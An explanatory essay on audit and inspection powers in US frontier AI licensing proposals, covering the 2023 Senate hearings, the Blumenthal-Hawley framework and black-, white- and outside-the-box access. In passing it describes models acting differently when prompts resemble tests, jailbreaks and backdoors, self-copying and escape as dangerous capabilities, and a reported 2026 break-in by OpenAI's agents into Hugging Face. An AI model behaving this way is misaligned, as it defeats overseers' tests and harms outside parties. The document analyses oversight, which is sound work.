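# Inspection and Audit Powers in Proposals to License Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

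## How a license gives a regulator access

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI systems. Executives, senators, advocacy groups and academics in the United States have proposed versions of it since May 2023, including the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published that September. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. The proposals differ on which companies would need permission, which agency would grant it, and how much access that agency would have to a company's records, data centers, staff and models.

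Licensing is an old legal device. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Ruhl and Biber (2014) describe how a legislature prohibits an activity by statute, then gives an agency discretion to authorize it on terms the agency sets. Local, state and federal agencies issue millions of such permits, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. Ruhl and Biber accept as accurate the legal scholar Richard Epstein's description of the device, which he had attacked two decades earlier as an enormous power in the state.

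An ordinary rule lets a company act first and leaves the government to discover and prove a breach. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier AI roughly as the United States licenses aircraft designs, retells an example from the early history of American drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sent out 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine that its laboratory had checked for flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. More than 100 people died before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had retrieved the last of it. The next year Congress passed a law that let FDA staff inspect drug factories and required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company that withheld the evidence could not sell the drug, whereas previously the government had to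 find the danger itself.

### Application, conditions and revocation

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Congress has made it unlawful to start a training run of that size without a license. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total over a training run is a common measure of a model's scale. Larkfield's run would be twice the reporting threshold set by President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

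Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, Larkfield would first have to apply for a "Training Authorization". Its application would cover the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress during training, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. How closely the agency examines the application depends on the type of permit. Biber and Ruhl (2016) distinguish specific permits, for which the agency gathers extensive facts about one applicant's plans, from general permits, which cover a whole category of activity with little scrutiny of each case. The proposals for frontier AI mostly assume specific permits, since few companies can afford training runs this large.

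Even the operation count that brings Larkfield under the law needs checking. If the company uses 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, its cluster performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second, or 2 × 10^26 over a run of 10^7 seconds (about 116 days). An application that listed 25,000 chips for the same 116 days would put the run at 10^26, right at the threshold. An official could not catch the error from the application alone and would need purchase records, the logs of the run, or a walk through the data center.

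An agency can write continuing conditions into a license, requiring the developer to report incidents, submit to audits and let officials in. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives examples of conditions that a license to develop could include: security strong enough to protect models from theft, registers of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The scheme in *Certified Safe* goes further. The regulator monitors training while it and the company draw up a list of requirements for lawful release, and the company plans an experiment for each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterward.

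A regulator can also threaten to take the license away. In early 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors could examine them. *Certified Safe* concludes from powers like this that a regulator that can force a recall effectively controls the decision to release. This is true for a company that runs its model on its own servers and can switch it off, but not for one that has published its model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), because anyone who copied them still has the model. Suspending Larkfield's license mid-run would idle 50,000 chips, so the company has a strong reason to answer an auditor's letter. The scale of that disruption may also make the agency reluctant to suspend the license over anything minor.

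The conditions matter most when the application was false or the company has since departed from it. *Certified Safe* lists three ways this could happen, none of which paperwork alone would reveal: a firm could falsify its test data, covertly use a model internally, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved.

### Licensing, registration, audit, inspection and evaluation

Writers on AI policy use these five words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about the proposals comes from that.

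A **license** (or permit) is government permission without which an activity is unlawful. The FDA's approval of a new drug is one.

Under **registration**, a developer must give a regulator specified information but does not need its approval. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government but did not require them to get its consent before going ahead.

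In an **audit**, a government or private body systematically checks a company's practices, records or systems against a stated standard. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of the automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions.

In an **inspection**, officials use legal powers to examine a company's premises, systems, records or staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

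An **evaluation** tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behavior, usually before release. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Specialists use "evaluation" and "audit" in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes AI systems or the organizations operating them. It reserves "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for training compute, and its frontier AI audit combines both. In the narrower sense used here, an evaluation of Larkfield's model could find that it helps with cyberattacks, while an audit could find that Larkfield ignored its own policy for handling that capability. A license can require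 either one, but both can also be done without a license, and most evaluations so far have been voluntary.

### What there is to see at an AI company

Before training starts, Larkfield has a training plan, a computation budget, a security plan, source code and a very large store of training data. During the run it accumulates logs and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. When the run ends it has the weights, which *Certified Safe* describes as amounting to a single computer file. It also has the results of its own tests, transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave, and the designs of the filters that screen what users send and receive. Once people use the model, Larkfield also has the instructions it gives the model, logs of the model's answers, and records of the actions the model took when operating other software.

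Much of what an inspector needs to know is about the company rather than the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what its staff do when an alarm sounds. Brundage and colleagues trace risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and add that harm can arise even when a company never offers a model to outsiders. They would therefore let auditors see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point using a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before any final model existed, so tests of the finished product could not have caught it.

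Two developers have since voluntarily opened some of this to outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it shares information with the evaluators rather than publishing it because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A month later OpenAI named four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and talks with researchers and engineers.

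Access to staff proved harder to get. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. An agency with a legal power to interview staff could do so without asking the company.

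### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

A right to examine "the model" can mean very different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for what an auditor might learn from documents and data.

A tester with black-box access sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the legal minimum. The evidence concerns the system under audit itself, the method works with any internal design, and anyone can easily repeat a query. But a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so finding no failures proves little. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a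 model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior). The tester also cannot tell the model's behavior from the effect of the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. This claim has become less plausible since 2024. In discussing Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, Apollo Research raised the concern that a model's outputs may differ when a prompt resembles a test.

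White-box access lets a tester examine a model's weights, the intermediate values it computes (activations), and how small changes would alter its output (gradients), and also train the model further (fine-tuning). A tester can use gradients to work out how to change an input to make the model fail, while a black-box tester has to search for such changes. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning lets a tester see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, since training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training.

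Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's opinions, shows why white-box access can give stronger evidence than black-box access. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but only for the questions tried. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal values differ at all between the two users. If no classifier can use those values to tell the users apart, the model has nothing on which to base a slanted answer. These methods are imperfect, and thorough analysis of large models remains an unsolved problem. White-box access also does not show a regulator how the company behaved.

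Outside-the-box access gives a regulator information that it cannot get by querying a finished model. It covers a developer's methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Auditors of widely used training datasets, for example, found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test reports show a regulator what a developer knew and how it responded. However, documents do not show how the model behaves, and their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that wrote them.

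*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) extends this scheme by separating access to the model from information about it and by treating time as a third dimension. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, too little to design new tests or rerun failed ones. More of one dimension does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Evaluators can also get little information. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

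Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private. That may already be out of date, because Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is to analyze models during training runs, which probably requires some access to their internals.

Researchers don't agree on what "white-box" and "grey-box" access mean. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and action traces, but not to the model's weights or training data. If a law granted "grey-box access", a licensee could dispute what that covered, so a statute would do better to list the items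 a regulator can inspect. The same paper notes that a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get more. A license condition can require that cooperation.

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Even grey-box data can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. As safeguards, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, develop their tests on a mock model before the company runs them on the real one, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for an on-site environment of this sort. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be the greater danger to trade secrets, since rival developers regularly try to hire them. That comparison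 is less reassuring about a government office that keeps copies of several companies' weights, because it covers only what people know.

### Seven questions for any proposal

1. **Who needs permission?** A law can pick out companies by the size of their training runs, by their revenue or by what their models can do. Larkfield's run falls under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and escapes one of 10^27.
2. **For what act?** If only release requires a license, Larkfield can finish its 116 days of training, and use the model internally, before any official has looked. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests licensing development as well for this reason, though only for the highest-risk activities.
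3. **Who looks?** It may be the agency's own staff, a government laboratory or a private auditor. Some proposals since 2024 would license the auditors instead of the developers.
4. **Which records?** A summary of test results is a much smaller demand than the full transcripts, the training logs or the source code.
5. **Does access reach the weights?** An official may be able to query the model, run tools on its internals or hold a copy, and each is a separate power with its own risk of theft.
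6. **Does access reach premises and staff?** This includes whether officials may enter a data center unannounced and speak to an engineer without the company's approval.
7. **What happens on refusal?** Larkfield may refuse to hand over a log, and the agency may refuse the license. The first refusal could cost a fine, a court case or the permission itself. For the second, a law has to fix a deadline and say what silence means: the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to turn a drug down, and Congress lengthened that to 180 in 1962.

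## Calls for a licensing agency in the Senate hearings of May and July 2023

Witnesses answered few of these seven questions when senators first asked them about licensing frontier AI. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held hearings on May 16 and July 25, 2023, with Richard Blumenthal as chair and Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Of the six witnesses, four supported licensing, one wanted mandatory tests before release, and one preferred rules on how people use AI. All six said more about who should need permission than about what officials could then examine.

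### Permission: the May hearing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) quotes his written statement as proposing "licensing or registration requirements", which would have left approval optional.

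In the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham compares AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under his questioning, Altman agreed that AI tools should also require a license and that an agency should be able to take it away.

Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the license from developers that broke its safety standards. Under those standards, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape onto other computers, before anyone could deploy it. Outside experts would audit the results so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency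 alone. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in AI development, Altman replied that audits and standards that a model must pass before training mattered more, so his license would have covered training as well as release.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest licensing threshold to write would be an amount of computation, though regulators would have to lower it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. When asked for examples, he gave a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents.

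Altman's example about beliefs fits poorly with the rest of his testimony. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems to come, and that the models of 2023 didn't need it. But Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, had already told the senators about a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. A licensing test based on influencing beliefs might therefore have covered products already on sale.

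Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, wanted a safety review before a company released a system widely and an agency to monitor it afterward, with the power to recall it. His model was the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would submit a safety case arguing that the benefits of its system outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would decide whether the developer had addressed enough of the dangers. He thought a job this large probably needed a cabinet-level organization, and he also favored an international agency.

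Marcus's proposal differed from Altman's by tying review to the number of users. He worried about companies releasing a system to 100 million people with no outside scrutiny, and suggested they could first try it on one million or ten million. Larkfield could finish its training run and start selling access before it had enough users to trigger a review. An agency would learn more from the early users than from laboratory tests, but it would have no say over training or the company's internal use of the model.

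Marcus cited Auto-GPT as an example of software that an external agency should have checked for cybersecurity risks before its release. Somebody outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released plugins for ChatGPT, and it let a language model use the internet and write source code with little supervision. Marcus did not address the difficulty that OpenAI could have passed a review of its own model and plugins without anyone foreseeing Auto-GPT, and that Auto-GPT's builder was not a frontier developer.

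Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Congress would define the highest-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies in those areas would assess the impact of their systems, test them for bias, and attest that they had done so. People would also have to be told when they were dealing with AI.

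She wanted the rules to apply where the technology affects people, because that is where harm occurs. Existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she feared that waiting for a new agency would slow action on present harms. She also noted that a company that discriminated in hiring or lending was already liable, whether or not it used software to decide.

Montgomery was less opposed to a license than this suggests. She told Graham she didn't think a new agency was necessary, but that some tools might need a license. Later she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that there could be a need for a specialized agency. Two senators found weaknesses in her main argument. Chris Coons said the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono observed that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to sort tools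 by use. A rule on uses would also give officials no reason to look at Larkfield during its 116 days of training.

### Permission: the July hearing

Four days before the July hearing, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable. At the hearing, he listed ideas on which he saw agreement forming, including licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development, and testing and auditing by independent third parties or, preferably, by a new government body (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024)).

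Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose research helped create modern AI, called for licensing people as well as organizations. Licensees would have to evaluate and reduce potential harm, allow independent audits, and accept restrictions on systems that posed unacceptable risks. One of his aims was to limit access to powerful systems. He estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. He didn't explain the calculation to the senators, and the figure is better read as a sign of how strongly he felt than as a forecast.

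Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international body. He emphasized recalls. If a system defamed real people or helped terrorists build biological weapons, he wanted the regulator to remove it from the market until the developer could show that it would not happen again. He also wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or replicated itself.

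Russell favored recall because he thought no government agency could match the developers' resources. He put investment in companies pursuing human-level AI at roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times what the National Science Foundation had for all the sciences it funds. He argued that the threat of recall would make the developers spend their own money on understanding their systems, because a company that couldn't explain a failure would have to redesign the product or go out of business.

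He compared this with nuclear power, where regulators once required evidence that a reactor design would have no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, and later raised the standard to one in ten million years. Engineers can calculate this risk because they understand the materials and the backup systems. Nobody had a comparable understanding of large language models, so regulators could not have based a license on a similar figure.

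Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for audits and for new models to pass a rigorous set of safety tests "before they can be released to the public at all". Third parties and national security experts in government would run some of the tests. He did not call this a license, but it would be one in the sense used here if Congress made it unlawful to release a model that had not passed. Amodei described the effect as prior restraint. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests.

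Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. They found that existing tools could supply some of the knowledge missing from textbooks and search engines, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that systems might fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, and he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. The forecast was an extrapolation by a company with an interest in being seen as careful, and the senators had only his summary of the study. Congress did not pass the tests he wanted by his date.

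Amodei also gave the strongest warning about relying on tests. He said the science was in its infancy, and that if nobody could measure the danger, the regulatory apparatus would be a rubber stamp. Blumenthal said he had learned in a conversation that one company assigned graduate students the kind of biological testing for which Anthropic had hired leading experts, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that the standard had to be high, but he cared more that regulators could replace a test once they learned it was unreliable. He also wanted a power to recall models, because he expected some to pass their tests and later turn out to be dangerous.

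### Access: what officials would have seen

The spoken proposals look much thinner once permission is set aside.

| Witness | Who would look | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Outside experts and the licensing agency | A model's results against safety thresholds |
| Marcus | Independent scientists before release, an enforcement arm afterward | The systems and their training data, with power to run tests |
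| Montgomery | Mainly the company itself | Impact assessments, with disclosure of training data and performance |
| Bengio | Independent auditors | Unspecified |
| Russell | Third-party testers | Unspecified |
| Amodei | Third parties and government experts | The model, through tests before release |

None of the six witnesses asked for officials to have the power to examine a model's weights, enter a data center or interview staff. Weights came up as something to protect, since Amodei wanted companies to secure the models stored on their servers against theft and Bengio worried about developers publishing their models' weights. The witnesses also said little about company records such as training logs and internal safety reports, although an auditor would need some of them to check what a company had done.

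Marcus came closest to describing an inspection. He told Blumenthal that the rules would need enforcement staff with the power to examine AI systems and their training data and to run their own tests. He did not say whether examining a system meant querying it or studying its internals. He gave a good reason for access to training data. A model may have memorized test questions, and an examiner who doesn't know what it was trained on cannot tell whether it is recalling the answers or working them out.

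Altman's proposal left a gap in how the agency would determine who needed a license. If the license depended on computation, the agency would have to know how much a company had used, and an auditor who saw only the finished model's scores would not notice if the company had understated its chips. Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which has a similar problem because somebody must test a model before the agency knows whether its developer needed a license.

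Russell had spent three years negotiating with a large social media platform for access to its data, which it had no legal duty to provide, only for the company to back out at the end. When he told an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the official said that he was about the tenth person with the same story. AI developers have since let some evaluators in, but a developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

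Blumenthal also proposed requiring AI companies to report serious failures, as airlines and aircraft makers do to the Federal Aviation Administration. All three July witnesses nodded, and Amodei saw no conflict between the requirement and innovation. It would have given a regulator records that a test cannot produce, but only those the company recognized as reportable and chose to send.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's papers of May 2023

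OpenAI went further on access later in May. "Governance of superintelligence", a short paper by Altman and two colleagues, proposed an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, for AI projects above a threshold of capability or resources. The authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. At the hearing, Altman had mentioned the nuclear agency to Senator Richard Durbin as a precedent for international cooperation, but had not discussed its inspectors.

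The comparison suggests visits to facilities, but the paper did not specify what inspecting a system would involve. It also gave the power to a body that governments would first have to create by agreement. Graham had already told Altman that no world organization would get this right unless it dealt with China.

Microsoft's paper of the same month, "Governing AI", proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Licensing the data centers would make the model licenses easier to enforce. If Larkfield rents its chips, the cloud company has records of how many Larkfield used and for how long, and an official could compare those records with Larkfield's application. A regulator could also attach security conditions to the building where the weights are stored.

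Microsoft was a large owner of data centers, and a rule that powerful models may run only in licensed facilities would bring business to whoever could get a facility licensed quickly. Microsoft was also OpenAI's major investor, with a stake that Hawley, citing press reports, put at close to 49 percent. Its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, appeared at a Senate hearing in September 2023 (Miller 2023, *Transcript*).

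### The objection that licenses protect incumbents

Durbin told the May witnesses that he couldn't recall large companies ever before pleading with senators to regulate them. The companies may have asked for a license requirement because they meant what they said about the dangers. Marcus, who was no ally of OpenAI, sat next to Altman and said that Altman's sincerity was obvious. The companies may also have expected the rules to hurt their competitors more than themselves. Both explanations could be true, and the effect on competition would be the same whatever the motive.

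Although Marcus supported an agency, he warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but does little except drive out small companies, because only big ones can carry the burden. Blumenthal also worried that rules could help the largest companies grow and shut out competitors. Altman conceded that regulation could be a burden, and said a careless law would slow down small startups and open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify.

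Bengio put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million. If the lawyers, auditors and security needed for a license cost $5 million, they would add 5 percent to that cost, but they would cost five times the entire budget of a startup that spends $1 million adapting an open model.

Hawley's objection was broader and would apply even if a license cost nothing. He said that for a hundred years federal agencies had usually ended up controlled by the interests they were supposed to regulate. Blumenthal said much the same in July. The problem is worse with AI because the companies employ so many of the experts. Blumenthal predicted that their scientists would outmatch an agency without enough scientific talent of its own.

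At the May hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The question was only half-serious, but an agency that hired from a list supplied by a company it licensed would have a conflict of interest from the start.

The respectful tone of the hearing also worried some observers. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* contrasted the senators' treatment of Altman with the rough handling technology executives usually get, and quoted Blumenthal telling reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

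Altman replied that licensing would apply only above a threshold, which would cover OpenAI, Google and the few others at the front, and that lighter rules would apply to everyone else. This works well for a startup with $1 million to spend, but less well for a new company trying to reach the front. Larkfield, for example, would cross the threshold on its first large run and have to build a compliance department while trying to catch up with rivals that already had one. Altman also expected the computation threshold to fall as algorithms improved, which would bring in developers who were exempt when the law passed. Established companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over where the threshold was set.

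Exempting companies by size has a different weakness, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Altman acknowledged that people could do great harm with smaller models and that their developers would still have to follow some rules. Congress could exempt small firms from fees and paperwork while still requiring tests of dangerous models, but the tests are probably the main expense.

Open-source developers cannot monitor a model's users once they have published its weights, or withdraw the model if the agency revokes their license. Bengio regarded this as a reason for governments to prevent the release of more large open-source models, and said that others can cheaply retrain a published model for a harmful purpose. He had long advocated open source and thought that only a tiny minority of code was dangerous enough to restrict.

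Amodei made a similar distinction. He thought that small and medium-sized open models did more good than harm, and that the open models released so far posed relatively limited risks, but he was very concerned about what larger ones could do within a few years. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about LLaMA, a language model that had leaked beyond its intended users. Blumenthal also cited Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had adapted to make sexual images without the subjects' consent.

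The objection combines two concerns that need separate answers. A threshold can protect students and startups who work with small open models. Strict licensing would also have threatened Meta's strategy of publishing models, but Meta was one of the richest companies in the world, and the rules Bengio wanted would burden such developers intentionally. Anyone who thinks the largest models should also be open has to dispute the estimate of the danger.

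Conflict-of-interest rules address Hawley's complaint more directly. Congress could bar the agency's officials from owning shares in the companies they license and from working for those companies soon after leaving the agency. Blumenthal and Hawley included rules of this kind in the framework they published in September. Such rules would make it harder to hire qualified staff, because few people understand frontier models and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Bengio suggested relying on academics, who have reputations to protect, although he admitted that some of them have commercial ties too. Strict rules would therefore need to come with high salaries, or the agency would lack the expertise to tell when developers were misleading it.

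Hawley's own remedy was a federal right of action, which would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the developer, whether or not an agency had been captured by industry. Blumenthal came to see it as a check on agencies, and in July the witnesses nodded when he asked for their support. It would also let plaintiffs use the courts to demand internal documents that a friendly regulator never requested.

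Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of an enormous claim changes behavior long before any verdict. His reply is plausible for the harms he listed, such as false medical advice, but weak for the biological attack that Amodei feared, because the damage could exceed anything a company could pay. Lawsuits would supplement a license well, but they come too late to replace it.

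Altman's other defense was that the market would be concentrated anyway. He told Booker that few companies could afford to train frontier models, and that a small number is easier to watch. He was probably right that the cost of computing would keep out far more competitors than the cost of a license. But if there will only ever be a handful of licensees, each will be so important to the agency that it will find it hard to refuse any of them. The same concentration frightened Marcus, because a few companies could shape people's beliefs with data that nobody outside could see.

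### Altman's testimony in May 2025

Two years later Altman testified to the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee, alongside Microsoft's Brad Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from 2023, when he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models. He told senators that the country needed to keep doing what had worked for so long and avoid a silly mistake. According to press reports, he also said that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

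Altman had already raised some of these concerns in 2023. He told Senator Peter Welch that an agency could slow American industry until China or somebody else moved ahead, and he wanted licensing mainly for systems more powerful than those of the day. A generous reading is that he thought the time for licenses had not yet come. But it is hard to reconcile calling prior approval disastrous with his 2023 testimony, in which he put the agency at the top of his list for Kennedy and agreed with Graham that AI tools should need a license.

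OpenAI's reversal on licensing counts against the simplest regulatory capture explanation. If the company had wanted a license mainly to keep rivals out, it would probably have kept asking for one as its rivals multiplied. It may have judged by 2025 that an approval process would delay its own releases more than it would hinder anyone else, or it may have followed a change of mood in Washington. Altman could have been sincere in 2023 under either explanation. Both suggest that Congress should not count on a developer's support for licensing to last until there is a bill.

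## The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of September 2023

About six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published their own licensing plan. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, dates the announcement to September 8, 2023, and quotes Blumenthal calling the plan the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections. The one-page blueprint, which Senator Blumenthal's office posted online, has five headings: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Most of the text relevant to inspection is in one five-sentence paragraph under the licensing heading.

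### Who would need a license, and on what terms

The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models or models used in high-risk situations. It gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the example of the first kind and facial recognition as the example of the second. Larkfield would have to register as a developer of the first kind on any reasonable reading, but the framework sets no computation threshold or capability test for closer cases. Whether a model is of the second kind depends on how customers use it. A company that sells a general image-recognition model may learn only later that a police department uses it to identify faces, and the framework does not make clear whether the company must then register.

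The heading refers to a licensing regime, but the first sentence would have companies "register", which in the sense used here requires nobody's approval. The next sentence is closer to a license because it lists conditions that a developer must meet. The senators did not specify which act would be unlawful without a license, so Larkfield would not know whether to apply before its 116 days of training or only before selling access.

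To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over where data comes from and how the company uses it) and reporting adverse incidents. Each program would leave records that an official could ask for. But the framework would only require a company to have a testing program, whereas Altman had wanted models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities. Larkfield could test carefully, find that its model helps with cyberattacks, release it anyway, and arguably still meet the condition. The oversight body could close this gap by writing a pass mark into its rules.

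The body would have authority to audit "companies seeking licenses". It would do the auditing itself, whereas Altman and Bengio had wanted outside experts. The audits would cover companies as well as their models, so an auditor could check whether Larkfield's staff follow its risk plan, which the earlier witnesses had mostly not addressed.

The framework also suggests that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the federal body. Both senators had been state attorneys general. If the federal body became too close to the companies, the states could still bring cases. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff would address the same danger. The senators did not say whether the states would share the audit power. Without it, a state might have to sue using only the evidence the federal body chose to share.

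### Researchers' access and the public database

The framework's transparency provisions would require developers to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. This would have helped Russell, whose negotiations with a social media platform failed. "Data" could mean test results, samples of the model's answers or the training data itself, and only the last would address Marcus's worry about memorized test questions. The senators also did not define who counts as an independent researcher.

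Even so, this is the framework's most specific right of access. It would give a university team a clearer claim to a developer's data than the licensing agency would have.

The oversight body would also run a public database with information on models, significant incidents and failures that caused harm. Officials could use it to compare what a company tells customers with what it wrote in its license application. A company has less reason to report a near miss candidly if its rivals and its customers' lawyers will read the entry, and some details of a failure could help an attacker repeat it. A statute would probably need to provide for a confidential file as well as the public database.

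### What the audit clause leaves out

The audit clause refers to companies seeking licenses and does not mention companies that already have one, as Larkfield would once licensed. Yet two of the dangers described earlier, covert internal use of a model and deployment of a different model from the approved one, would arise mainly after approval. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, also describes the power as covering companies seeking licenses.

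The clause could be read to cover companies that already hold licenses. The word "maintaining" implies continuing duties, and if licenses expired every year, every holder would become an applicant again each year. Adding "or holding" to the clause would also solve the problem. But if Congress had copied the phrase into a statute unchanged, a licensee could have resisted an audit by arguing that the power covered only applicants.

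The clause also doesn't cover companies that never apply. Larkfield might decide that its model is not "sophisticated", or undercount its chips and conclude that it needs no license. The lack of a subpoena power, meaning a power to order a company to produce documents or testimony, matters most in these cases. An applicant that ignores a letter risks losing its license, but a company that denies it needs one risks much less.

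The framework contains no right to enter premises either. An official who doubted Larkfield's chip count would have to ask the company for its purchase records and could not inspect the site to confirm they were complete. The official also could not check who has physical access to the servers.

Without access to the model, officials would be auditing the company's account of its own tests. They could not repeat a test, train the model further to see what it does when it no longer refuses, or confirm that the model on sale is the one they licensed. Under the national security heading, the senators wanted to limit transfers of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Theft of Larkfield's weights would defeat that purpose, yet none of the four required programs is expressly about security. An auditor who asked how Larkfield guards its weights would have to argue that the question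 falls under risk management.

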